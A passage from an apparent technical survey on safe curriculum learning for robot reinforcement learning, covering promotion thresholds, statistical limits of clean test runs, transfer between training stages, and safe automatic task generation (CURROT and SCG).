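| 1 | No | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | 4 | 3 (moves on) | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | 2 | | 1 |
| 8 | No | 1 | | 1 |
| 9 | Yes | 3 | | 1 |
| 10 | Yes | 2 | | 2 |
| 11 | Yes | 2 | | 3 (moves on) |

The lenient rule promotes the robot after six epochs, although two of the three successful epochs exceeded the actual cost limit. The strict rule takes nearly twice as long, but the robot it promotes is well inside the limit. In epoch 8, the robot had a very low cost but did not complete an episode, perhaps because it hardly moved. Neither rule counts that epoch, because without the completion test a robot could advance by standing still.

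The counter does not reset after a bad epoch, so in the example the cost of 8 in epoch 5 delays the lenient promotion by only one epoch. A robot that succeeds in one epoch out of ten will still move on after about 30 epochs. A stricter designer could require consecutive successes. The rule also never sends a robot back to an easier task, although one of the methods that inspired it does.

With PPO-Lagrangian, this adaptive curriculum had lower regret than both the fixed curriculum and direct training, whether the final task was task 4, task 5 or the target task. The initial cost spike was again smaller. Both curricula earned slightly less reward than direct training. Success rates were closer together. A test episode counted as a success if the robot reached the goal and kept its cost below the limit.

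### Robots that never move on

A promotion rule can keep a robot from ever reaching the target task. Most of the robots trained with PPO-Lagrangian or early stopping eventually reached it, but many of those trained with CUP or FOCOPS stayed on an earlier task for the rest of the run.

The reason is uncertain, but these algorithms may have settled at costs just above the threshold. In the example above, a robot whose expected cost levels off at 3 would pass the lenient test but never the strict one. The strict setting would then keep it from moving on to the task it has to learn, even though 3 is well within the cost limit.

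*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), which examines a staged training pipeline for a humanoid, recommends checking in advance that a threshold can be met. The designer runs a reference movement through the stage once and measures its score. If the threshold is no higher than this score, at least one policy can pass. One of the humanoid's thresholds required a foot to be in the air for 50% of each swing, but the reference movement reached only about 30% at half its full amplitude. For Toonen and Simão's tasks, a hand-written route around the hazards could serve as the reference.

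A promotion test can also be too easy to pass, and this fault is harder to notice. In the same humanoid pipeline, a test raised the difficulty seven times, at intervals of 41 to 44 training iterations. The program allowed at most one increase about every 41.7 iterations, so the test had almost never delayed promotion, and a timer would have had the same effect. *Beyond Reward Hacking* therefore recommends recording how often a test blocks promotion and treating a curriculum with no blocked promotions as unvalidated.

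In S2M-Trek, the robot must pass six tests at once before it gets another ball, including limits on how often it is in a dangerous state and how close the balls come to the edge of the plate. The limits loosen as balls are added to allow for the greater difficulty, so a promotion late in the curriculum is weaker evidence of safety than an early one.

A fixed schedule at least guarantees that every robot reaches the target task. The racing curriculum mentioned above switches at a preset step, and *HASARD* (2025), a set of simulated safety tasks, divides training time evenly between difficulty levels. CORAL also uses a fixed schedule, which keeps the curriculum identical across runs but cannot adapt to how fast the robot learns in a particular run. Toonen and Simão found that many of their adaptive robots changed tasks at roughly the same times. They suggest that a designer could run the adaptive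 version first and use its typical switching times to build a better fixed schedule.

On a physical robot, this compromise would need some care, because a typical time for moving on is too early for the slower learners. A safer variant might keep the promotion test and add a deadline. If the robot hasn't passed by then, a person inspects it and decides whether the robot or the threshold is at fault.

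### What happens when the target task begins

Regret is low during a curriculum partly because the designer has removed hazards from the early tasks. Suppose that, under the fixed schedule, a robot learns nothing from the six early tasks and never exceeds the limit on them, then exceeds it by the same amount in every epoch of the target task. Over 3,000 epochs, its regret would still be 23% lower than that of a robot that started on the target task, even though it would be no safer on that task, because it spends 700 of those epochs on the early tasks.

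The experiment on task 4 is better evidence because the robots spent only 100 of 1,000 epochs on easier tasks. If nothing had carried over, the cost spike would have appeared in full at epoch 100, and regret would have been at most about a tenth lower than with direct training (assuming costs do not rise later in training). A larger drop has to come from something the robots learned. The smaller spike that Toonen and Simão describe also suggests that some skill carried over.

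This is harder to judge with the adaptive curriculum, because a CUP or FOCOPS robot that never reaches the target task has no regret there, and its total may look excellent. To account for this, a researcher could start counting regret at the first episode of the target task, report how many robots reached it, and compare robots after the same number of steps on it. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares curricula with direct training on its hardest level. The next section covers its results and those of HASARD.

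Success on the target task was also poor. Toonen and Simão plot PPO-Lagrangian's success rate on a scale from 0 to 1 for tasks 4 and 5, but only up to 0.2 for the target task, so even the best of the three versions succeeded in at most about one test episode in five. The curriculum reduced harm while the robots failed to learn the task reliably. That has some value, but it leaves open whether the benefit would last if training continued until the robots succeeded. A robot that has to drive closer to hazards to reach the goal more often might later accumulate the regret it had avoided.

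Finally, all of this harm is simulated. A hazard in these tasks is a marked zone on the floor, which Toonen and Simão compare to difficult ground that uses up a robot's energy. Crossing one adds to the recorded cost but doesn't damage the robot. On a physical robot, the first serious collision could end the run, and the chance of such a collision would then matter more than a lower average cost.

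### How much a clean test proves

Many teams would promote a physical robot in a simpler way, by running a few test episodes and moving on if nothing goes wrong. Short tests of this kind prove very little. If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and episodes are independent, the probability of $n$ clean episodes in a row is

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1 - p)^n$$

A policy that fails 5% of the time passes a test of 20 episodes without a failure with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate $p$ after a test with no failures. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of $p$ at which the policy would have only a 5% chance of passing.

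| Clean episodes in a row | Chance that a policy with a 5% failure rate passes | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | About 1 in 5 million | 1% |

Tests with 10 or 20 episodes are common. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a model that watches video, typically evaluates each policy on 20 episodes in simulation and 10 on a real robot. That is reasonable for tracking progress, which is the purpose of these evaluations. It is too few for a safety test, because a robot that breaks something in one episode out of four could still get through ten without breaking anything. SOLE-R1 also counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the goal at any moment, so a robot that lifts a glass and then drops it would pass.

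Repeating the test makes it weaker still. A robot that fails a promotion test normally trains more and takes it again. If its true failure rate stays at 5%, it has an 89% chance of passing the 20-episode test at least once in five attempts. A designer can compensate by making each test longer than the last or by requiring a second clean test before promotion.

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, a robot needs to complete 299 episodes without a failure. If the test allows one failure, it needs about 473 episodes. This is usually practical in a simulator. On hardware, if an episode and its reset take a minute, 299 episodes take about five hours, and a curriculum with six promotions needs about 30 hours of testing. The test also puts the robot at risk, though a team can limit that by stopping at the first failure.

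Such a strict test would also hold back many good robots. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% completes 300 episodes without a failure only about 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate must be below about 1 in 2,800 episodes. If a designer requires this test before every promotion, no robot may ever move on, as with an overly strict $\beta$.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes a less demanding test for a system that improves robot policies automatically. The system compares the new policy's success rate with that of the best policy so far and calculates the margin of error for the difference. It accepts the new policy if the improvement is at least one and a half times the margin, and otherwise runs another comparison to confirm the improvement. If the best policy so far succeeded in 14 of 20 episodes and the new one in 18, the improvement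 is 20 percentage points. The margin is about 24 points, so the system would accept the new policy immediately only if the improvement were at least 36 points. It would therefore run another comparison.

This protects against mistaking luck for progress. However, it tests whether a policy is better than the last one, and a better policy can still be too dangerous for the next stage.

Tests based on expected cost, like Toonen and Simão's, can also miss a rare disaster. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee safety in any individual episode.

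All of these tests measure behaviour in the stage the robot is about to leave. Three hundred failure-free episodes in a room with two obstacles show that the robot is safe in that room, but they give no bound on its failure rate in the next one, where the obstacles move or stand closer together. Small steps between stages may therefore do more for safety than long tests, because test results are more likely to hold in a room that is almost the same.

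### A simulated robot in a warehouse

*Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) tests a three-stage curriculum on a simulated wheeled robot that has to cross a room without a map. The robot trains with PPO and receives 51 laser distance readings, plus the distance and direction of its goal. It earns 300 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for crashing, and otherwise gains or loses a little as it moves closer to the goal or further away. The crash penalty is part of the reward, and there is no separate cost or cost limit.

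The first room contained two obstacles. The second added a U-shaped wall that forced the robot to take a longer route. The third had narrow corridors and obstacles placed to force detours. The robot moved on once it had a high success rate, and spent 1 million, 2 million and 3 million steps in the three rooms. For comparison, another robot trained for the same total of 6 million steps, all in the third and hardest room, where the staged robot had spent only half as many.

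Marzari and colleagues tried two ways of transferring the network from one room to the next. In one, they froze the first of its three hidden layers after the first room and the second layer after the second room, so that later training could not change them. In the other, called fine-tuning, they kept training all the layers.

After training, they tested the robots in the third room and in five rooms the robots had never seen. With frozen layers, the collision rate was on average 10.1 percentage points lower than with direct training. The reduction ranged from 7.6 points in the familiar room to 14 in one of the new ones, and the rate fell by almost half. The robot took slightly longer routes, which helped it keep away from obstacles.

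They also checked the finished networks against five rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close on the left, go straight or turn right". The checking software covers whole ranges of sensor readings, so it can find violations that test drives miss. The average violation rate was 6.9% with frozen layers, 9.4% with fine-tuning and 10.4% with direct training. The frozen network did slightly worse than the other two on one rule, which requires a left turn when there are obstacles ahead and on the right.

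All these figures describe the robots after training. Marzari and colleagues also wanted to reduce collisions during training, but for that period they recorded only the success rate. When the staged robot with frozen layers first entered the third room, it succeeded slightly more often than the other robot, which had already practised there for 3 million steps. It may well have crashed less often there too. But a robot can also fail by getting lost or running out of time, so the success curves don't show how many times either robot crashed while learning.

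The robot with fine-tuning trained in the same rooms, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but its collision rate in the tests was 0.8 points higher than with direct training, so the sequence of rooms alone did not make it safer. Marzari and colleagues suspect that, without frozen layers, training in each new room overwrote part of what the robot had learned in the previous one.

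## Carrying safe behaviour into the next stage

When a robot moves to a new stage, the training program can keep some of what the robot has learned and reset the rest. In Marzari and colleagues' experiment, the program kept the policy network, and the collision rate depended on whether later training could change the network's early layers. Most programs also store estimates of future reward and cost, a penalty weight, past experience, and the internal state of the optimiser (the routine that adjusts the network's weights). Any of these can prevent violations in the next stage or cause new ones.

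### What the program can keep

In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) studied a simple form of transfer, in which a camera-guided agent learns to avoid obstacles in a low-stakes environment and then moves to a more complex, high-stakes one. The policy weights hold skills such as steering and balance, but also habits from the old stage. They determine how widely the policy samples its actions, so a policy that has become nearly deterministic will keep taking its usual route after an obstacle appears on it.

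Value estimates come from separate networks called critics, which predict future reward or cost. A cost critic that predicts high cost just before a collision can be useful in many rooms, and *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) carries a learned estimate of danger from one task to the next. But a critic trained in a stage with few hazards can do harm. In SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost penalty to Soft Actor-Critic, the policy maximises predicted reward minus the penalty weight times predicted cost. If the critic predicts almost no cost near a new hazard, the penalty there will be tiny even when the weight is large.

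The penalty weight can be wrong for the new stage. As the previous section explained, it gradually falls to zero where there is little to hit, even if the robot arrives with a high weight from a crowded room. With that section's cost limit of 5 and step size of 0.05, a weight of 2.1 falls to zero in 11 batches at a cost of 1 per episode.

A program could restore the old penalty weight when hazards return, but too high a weight can make the robot stand still. Each batch in which it stands still lowers the weight by only 0.25, so going from 10 to 2 takes 32 batches. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) instead estimates the best weight for the target task when it transfers policies from earlier tasks. In simulation, agents using this method entered unsafe states less often than those using the alternatives.

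Stored experience matters only for some algorithms. PPO discards each batch after learning from it, while Soft Actor-Critic keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Training on old experience can keep the network from forgetting hazards that the new stage lacks, but it can also teach the wrong behaviour if the floor or the motors now respond differently. The old experience may also be replaced quickly. The buffer in *CRAX* holds the latest million steps, so if a curriculum divided 500 million steps equally among three stages, new experience would replace all the old experience within the first 0.6% of a stage.

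Unless it is reset, the optimiser carries information from one stage into the next, which is easy to overlook. Adam, a common choice, keeps a running average of recent gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the size of each change. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last ten updates and the second roughly the last thousand. Suppose the gradients fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 1 in an easy stage, then jump to a steady 10 when the robot meets new hazards. Within about 20 updates, Adam's changes grow to around five times their normal size, because the average of the squares still mostly reflects the easy stage. Resetting Adam at the start of the new stage would keep them at the normal size. PPO limits how much each batch can change the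 policy, which should soften the effect. Neither *HASARD* nor CRAX tests whether a reset makes training safer.

### How transfer goes wrong

Point Push, one of the simulated tasks in CRAX, shows how a robot could overfit to an easy stage. The robot has to push a block into a goal area while avoiding hazards. On Level 1 the goal stays still, so pushing the block towards the goal's current position works. On Levels 2 and 3 the goal moves, and the robot has to push towards where it will be. A robot that has spent a long time on Level 1 may keep chasing the goal from behind, possibly through hazards it would otherwise have avoided. (This is an illustration, as Point Push is not among the tasks for which CRAX reports curriculum results.)

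A robot can also lose a precaution it had already learned. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) used two constrained algorithms to pre-train simulated robots on a task with no goal. The robots earned reward for moving far at each step while staying within a limit on unsafe behaviour. They then had to reach goals. Starting from a safe policy did not make them safer than robots that learned from scratch, and it may have made them less safe. The problem was clearest for SAC-Lagrangian, which kept its old estimate of future reward as well as its policy.

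Yang and colleagues suspect that the policies adapted poorly to the new reward. This kind of pre-training does nothing to preserve precautions once the reward changes, because training the robot to reach a goal changes the same weights it uses to avoid hazards. The experiment can't show whether the robot forgot its precautions or, more simply, never learned any that covered the routes to the new goals.

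An agent can also fail by being too cautious. HASARD includes versions of its tasks with a cost limit of zero, where a violation ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. In one of them, the agent must collect weapons without exceeding its carrying capacity. PPO-Lagrangian mostly did nothing and earned an average reward of 0.01, compared with 7.51 under the normal limit. An agent that does nothing avoids violations but never learns which actions are safe. With a limit of zero, the penalty weight also cannot fall, so nothing encourages the agent to try again. HASARD suggests a curriculum that gradually lowers the limit to zero, but leaves it for future work.

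### Three difficulty levels in HASARD

HASARD runs on the engine of the video game Doom, and its agents see only first-person camera images. Its curriculum experiment covers two tasks. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items, and each harmful item it picks up adds 1 to its cost. The number of harmful items rises from 40 on Level 1 to 80 on Level 3, and on the higher levels the lights go out periodically. In Collateral Damage, the agent stands still and fires rockets at moving enemies, and each neutral character it kills adds 1 to its cost.

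The algorithm was the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian. One agent trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn, and another trained for all 300 million steps on Level 3. The table also includes the benchmark's main result for direct training, which used 500 million steps.

| Task | Training | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Level 3 only, 300 million steps | 6.65 | 3.89 |
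| Remedy Rush | Level 3 only, 500 million steps | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| Remedy Rush | Curriculum, 300 million steps | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | Level 3 only, 300 million steps | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Collateral Damage | Level 3 only, 500 million steps | 14.51 | 4.97 |
| Collateral Damage | Curriculum, 300 million steps | 15.32 | 5.22 |

The cost limit appears to be about 5, since this algorithm's costs settle close to that value on every level of both tasks. In Remedy Rush, the curriculum nearly tripled the reward for the same number of steps. Cost rose too, but the agent collected about 3.8 points of health for each harmful item, compared with 1.7 after direct training. In Collateral Damage, reward rose by about a third at almost the same cost. Much of that advantage may come from faster learning, because direct training came within about 5% of the curriculum's reward when given 500 million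 steps.

The researchers chose these two tasks because the algorithm did much worse on their higher levels, which suggested that a curriculum could help. The gains may therefore be larger than on a typical task.

All these costs describe the final policy, and HASARD does not count violations during the curriculum. The easier levels were not especially safe to train on. On Remedy Rush, plain PPO finished with a cost of 52 per episode on Level 1 and 68 on Level 3. An agent that ignores safety therefore does about three-quarters as much harm on the easiest level as on the hardest, and about half as much in Collateral Damage. The curriculum agent may have caused fewer violations during training than the agent trained without a curriculum, but its better final policy doesn't establish that.

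### Curriculum and transfer in CRAX

CRAX uses simulated robots with realistic physics and a cost limit of 25 per episode. It compares training directly on Level 3 with a curriculum that divides the same number of steps equally among the three levels. In a separate experiment, plain PPO trains on Level 3 with no cost limit for the first half of the steps, and a constrained algorithm then starts from its network and trains for the second half.

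The experiments cover four tasks. In Point Goal, a small robot drives to goals among hazards. In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target without crossing marked zones. In Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot steps between hazards, and in Humanoid Height, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling.

| Task | Effect of the curriculum | Effect of transfer from plain PPO | Cost of plain PPO on Level 3 |
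|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | No gain | No gain | 193 |
| Reacher Reach | Gain for all methods except the PID version | Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit | 106 |
| Humanoid Height | Gain | No gain | 54 |
| Walker Pathway | Gain | Gain | 37 |

The last column, taken from the benchmark's main results, suggests why transfer helped in only one task. In Walker Pathway, plain PPO walked well and exceeded the cost limit by less than half, so the constrained algorithm had little to correct. PPO-Lagrangian trained directly on that level was too cautious, earning less than a fifth of plain PPO's reward with a cost of 14.8 against a limit of 25. In Reacher Reach, plain PPO's cost was over four times the limit, and most algorithms failed to correct its behaviour. Four tasks are too few to confirm this pattern.

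Whether a curriculum helps may depend on how the levels differ. In the three tasks where it helped, each level mainly changes one quantity, such as the height of the ceiling. Point Goal also introduces new kinds of hazard. The robot can drive through every hazard on Level 1, but later levels add solid ones. However, Remedy Rush introduces darkness on its higher levels and still benefited from the curriculum, so a new kind of difficulty does not always prevent transfer.

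The benefit of a curriculum also depends on the algorithm. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian gained from a curriculum in both HASARD tasks but was the only method that did not gain in Reacher Reach. In CRAX, its penalty weight depends mostly on the current violation, so it may have less to carry over to the next stage than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. That would not explain why it gained in HASARD.

Ordinary training settings can affect results as much as a curriculum does. On Level 1 of Reacher Reach, lowering the cap on how much PPO can change the policy in one update raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 38 to 109, with its cost still near the limit. A curriculum might therefore show less benefit when compared with better-tuned direct training. Results also vary between runs. On Level 1 of Walker Pathway, the margin of error was still about 30% of the average after ten runs.

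### Final policies and violations along the way

In another experiment, CRAX measures violations during training, using a quantity close to constraint violation regret. This quantity is the average excess cost over the whole run divided by the cost limit, so a value of 1 means the robot exceeded the limit by 100% on average. The experiment covers four algorithms trained directly on Level 1 and does not include the curriculum or the transfer method.

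Its results show that an agent can learn quickly and finish with a safe policy, yet still do a lot of damage during training. In a task where a humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit, all four algorithms finished within the cost limit, but three of them had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, had an average value above 1. P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the most violations on all but one.

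The transfer method would be especially destructive on hardware. It spends half its steps on the hardest level with an algorithm that ignores cost, so the gain in Walker Pathway would come after a great many collisions. Training plain PPO in a simulator makes those collisions harmless, but the robot then faces the sim-to-real gap, which a later section covers.

### Training with a safe guide

Yang and colleagues proposed keeping the safe policy, which they call the guide, separate so that learning the new task cannot overwrite it. The guide trains in a controlled environment, where violations are acceptable, and earns reward for moving far while respecting the cost limit. The researchers then freeze the guide and train a new policy, the student, on the target task.

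In the most successful version, each episode begins with the student in control. After the first unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends. (The section on supervisors describes other ways to interrupt a learner.) The student also receives an adjusted reward:

$$r_t + \lambda \log \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight on cost, and $\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the guide would choose the student's action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. With a weight of 0.5, an action the guide would choose half the time lowers the reward by about 0.35, and one the guide would choose 1% of the time lowers it by about 2.3. The weight is high while the student is unsafe, so the student has a strong incentive to imitate the guide. As the student becomes safer, the weight falls and the task reward matters more.

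The student also learns from steps taken when the guide was in control. Because the guide acts differently from the student, the algorithm weights each of these steps by the student's probability of choosing the action divided by the guide's. If the student would choose it 10% of the time and the guide 40%, the step gets a weight of 0.25. The algorithm also sets upper and lower limits on these weights to keep learning stable.

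Yang and colleagues tested this in three Safety Gym environments with between one and eight hazards, measuring cost throughout training on the target task. Only their method and EGPO stayed within the limit the whole time. EGPO had help from an expert already trained on the target task, and its student was not safe without that expert. When Yang and colleagues let their own student act alone, it ended up with a similar policy but exceeded the limit early in training. When only their guide acted, training was safe but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy.

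This is stronger evidence about harm during training than HASARD or CRAX provides for their curricula, but it doesn't count the guide's own violations. If the guide trains in a laboratory, it may break equipment there. Yang and colleagues point out that one guide can help many students, so a single trained guide can serve several tasks. The guide also takes over only after an unsafe step, so it suits only harm that builds up gradually, as does stopping an episode at the cost limit.

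A mathematical guarantee covers the guide but not the student. A guide that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the target task if the available actions are the same, the target's cost limit is at least as high, and actions lead to the same expected costs in both. The last condition can easily fail on a physical robot, for example when its tyres wear down and it takes longer to stop.

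Later work tries to relax that condition. *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia and colleagues, 2024) trains the guide while disturbing its actions, then uses it to teach a student in a target task with unknown dynamics. The disturbances give the guide an incentive to stay further from hazards. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) also aims to keep transfer safe when the dynamics change, and in its experiments the policies remained safe in a new environment. However, larger safety margins could bring back excess caution. If the guide never enters a narrow gap, imitating it may discourage the student from learning to pass through one.

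## Generating the tasks automatically

Toonen and Simão designed seven tasks by hand, put them in order, and chose when to switch between them. If the floor plan changes, someone has to redo most of that work. When tasks differ only in a few numbers, such as the position of the goal, a program can set those numbers during training and make the tasks harder as the robot improves. Many such programs choose tasks based only on reward, which can lead the robot into hazards.

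### A family of tasks

A context $x$ is the list of numbers that picks one task out of a family. In the safety-maze, a simulated environment that Koprulu and colleagues adapted from an earlier maze, the context consists of the goal's two coordinates and a tolerance, which is how close the agent must come to the goal to succeed. The coordinates run from −9 to 9 and the tolerance from 0.25 to 5. A larger tolerance makes the goal easier to reach.

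Such a family of tasks is called a contextual constrained Markov decision process. Its tasks share the same states and actions, but the starting position, the effects of actions, the reward and the cost can depend on the context. The policy receives the context as an input, so one network can learn all the tasks.

A target distribution $\mu$ replaces the single target task. It gives the probability of each context that the robot will finally have to handle. If $J_r(\pi, x)$ and $J_c(\pi, x)$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$ in context $x$, the aim is

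$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[J_r(\pi, x)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[J_c(\pi, x)\bigr] \le d$$

A curriculum is a sequence of distributions that starts with easy contexts and approaches $\mu$. At the start of each episode, the program draws a context from the current distribution. The distribution can shift slightly after every batch of episodes, which avoids the sudden jumps between hand-built stages.

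### Moving the goals in small steps

Klink, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning via Constrained Optimal Transport*, introduced a method called CURROT that works this way. It represents the current distribution by a set of sample contexts, known as particles. To measure how far the curriculum still is from the target, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the particles would have to travel to match the target. The program draws an equal number of contexts from the target distribution and pairs each particle with one of them, so that the sum of the squared distances is as small as possible. With $N$ pairs, the distance is

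$$W_2(p, \mu) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2}$$

where $x_i$ is a particle and $y_i$ its partner. If the current goals are 1, 2 and 3 metres from the robot and the target goals are 7, 8 and 9 metres away, each goal has to move 6 metres and the distance is 6.

Earlier methods used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of contexts but ignores how far apart they are. In the same example, it treats goals at 1 metre and 6 metres as equally wrong, because neither overlaps with the target. A curriculum based on it can therefore skip the tasks between the easy and hard ones.

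CURROT chooses the next distribution $p$ by solving

$$\min_{p}\ W_2(p, \mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} J_r(\pi, x) \ge \zeta & \text{for every } x \text{ with } p(x) > 0 \\ W_2(p, q) \le \epsilon \end{cases}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a reward threshold, $q$ is the current distribution and $\epsilon$ limits how far $q$ can move in one update. The reward condition applies to each context separately. A condition on the average would be easier to satisfy but much less useful, since a curriculum could reach an average success rate of 50% by mixing trivial tasks with impossible ones.

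One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws contexts from the current distribution and runs an episode in each.
2. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
3. Contexts with enough reward go into a success buffer, and the others go into a failure buffer.
4. From both buffers, the program estimates how much reward the policy would earn in nearby contexts.
5. It moves each particle as close to its partner as the two conditions allow.

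The limit $\epsilon$ is there because the estimates in the fourth step become unreliable far from the contexts the agent has tried. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2023), a longer treatment, estimates the reward in a new context by averaging the results from neighbouring contexts, giving closer ones more weight.

CURROT works well for its original purpose. In a sparse-reward maze that requires reaching goals precisely, Klink and colleagues found that agents learned better with CURROT than with any of the other curriculum methods tested. CURROT also did best when a simulated two-legged walker had to cross obstacle courses, most of which were too hard to complete.

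CURROT depends on a sensible measure of distance between tasks. In one of the 2023 experiments, a long wall separated the easy goals from the target goals. The agent learned the target tasks when the program measured distance along the shortest walkable path, but earned no reward on them when it used straight-line distance with the height of the wall as an extra coordinate. *Tracking Control for a Spherical Pendulum via Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applies CURROT to a robot control problem, also treats the distance measure as crucial and compares two versions of it.

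### How a reward-driven curriculum leads into hazards

In the safety-maze, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and the target goals lie along the top. A hazard fills much of the space between. The safe route runs along the bottom row, up a column on the right and back along the top. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives and a cost of 0.25 when it enters the hazard. The cost limit is $d = 0$, so even a brief shortcut through the hazard exceeds it.

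CURROT begins with goals near the start and moves them towards the top, across the hazard. Goals in the hazard are close enough for the agent to reach quickly, so they pass the reward test. But no policy can safely reach a small goal in the middle of the hazard. As Koprulu and colleagues point out, the agent either drives in and incurs cost, or stays out and fails.

This invented example shows a single step. A particle represents a goal at (5, −8), on the bottom row, and its partner in the target distribution is at (8, 8). Rewards range from 0 to 1, the reward threshold is 0.6, and the goal can move at most 1.25 units. All the candidates have the same small tolerance.

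| Candidate position | Distance to partner | Estimated reward | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −8), no change | 16.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (5, −6.8), up into the hazard | 15.1 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| (5.8, −7.1), diagonally into the hazard | 15.3 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| (6.2, −8), right along the bottom row | 16.1 | 0.66 | 0 |

All four candidates earn enough reward, so CURROT picks the one closest to the partner, which is also the most dangerous. If the program also rejected contexts with a cost above 0.25, it would have to move the goal to the right. That would bring the goal only 0.2 units closer to its partner, but keep it on the safe route.

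A designer could instead measure distance differently, for example along paths that avoid the hazard. That might solve the problem in the safety-maze, but the designer would need a map of the hazards before training. Koprulu and colleagues use the costs that the agent records as it trains.

### Safe Curriculum Generation

Their method, Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), adds a condition on cost to CURROT's optimisation problem:

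$$\min_{p}\ W_2(p, \mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} J_r(\pi, x) \ge \zeta & \text{for every } x \text{ with } p(x) > 0 \\ J_c(\pi, x) \le \tilde{d} & \text{for every } x \text{ with } p(x) > 0 \\ W_2(p, p_+) \le \epsilon \end{cases}$$

The distribution $p_+$ represents the contexts in the success buffer, so each new distribution has to stay close to tasks on which the agent has succeeded. The cost threshold $\tilde{d}$ determines which contexts may enter the curriculum and is separate from the cost limit $d$, which the constrained reinforcement learning algorithm uses to train the policy.

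In the experiments, $d$ was 0 in every environment, while $\tilde{d}$ was 0.25 in the safety-maze and 1 in the others. The curriculum therefore accepted some contexts in which the agent was still violating the limit, and their costs added to regret. A threshold of zero would probably leave too few contexts early in training, when the agent enters hazards by accident.

Early in training, there may be no context where the agent is both safe and successful. SCG therefore works in three phases, looking for safe contexts first and only later for rewarding ones.

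**Low cost.** The program compares each new episode's cost with the median cost in the success buffer. If the episode's cost is no higher than the median, its context enters the success buffer, replacing the oldest entry once the buffer is full. Otherwise, the context goes into the failure buffer. As lower-cost contexts replace higher-cost ones, the median falls and the test becomes stricter. This phase ends when the median is at or below $\tilde{d}$.

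Next, the **high-reward** phase applies the same kind of test to reward. A context enters the success buffer if its reward is at least the median, and the phase ends when the median reaches the reward threshold $\zeta$.

**Approach to the target.** From then on, a context counts as successful only if its reward is at least $\zeta$ and its cost is at most $\tilde{d}$. The program updates the success buffer to bring its contexts as close as possible to the target distribution, much as CURROT does.

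In the first two phases, $p_+$ is a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, each centred on a context in the success buffer. The weight of context $i$ in the mixture is

$$\omega_i = \alpha\,\omega_i^{c} + (1 - \alpha)\,\omega_i^{r}$$

where $\omega_i^{c}$ is proportional to how far the context's cost is below the median, and $\omega_i^{r}$ to how far its reward is above the median. Contexts on the wrong side of a median get zero for that part. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between cost and reward.

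Suppose the success buffer holds five contexts from the safety-maze, with a median cost and a median reward of 0.5 each. These numbers are again invented, and a real buffer would hold far more contexts.

| Goal | Cost | Reward | Weight with α = 1 (cost only) | Weight with α = 0.75 | Weight with α = 0 (reward only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row | 0 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Right column | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
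| Edge of the hazard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside the hazard | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Top row | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using cost alone, the program gives no weight to the goal inside the hazard and concentrates on the bottom row and the right column. That goal would get two-thirds of the weight if the program used reward alone.

The next batch contains a goal with a cost of 0.3 and another with a cost of 0.8. The first is below the median of 0.5, so it enters the success buffer and replaces the oldest entry, say the one on the top row. The second goes into the failure buffer. The costs in the success buffer are now 0, 0.25, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5, and the median has fallen to 0.3. If the following batch replaces the goal inside the hazard with one with a cost of 0.1, the median falls to 0.25, which equals $\tilde{d}$, so the program starts looking for high rewards.

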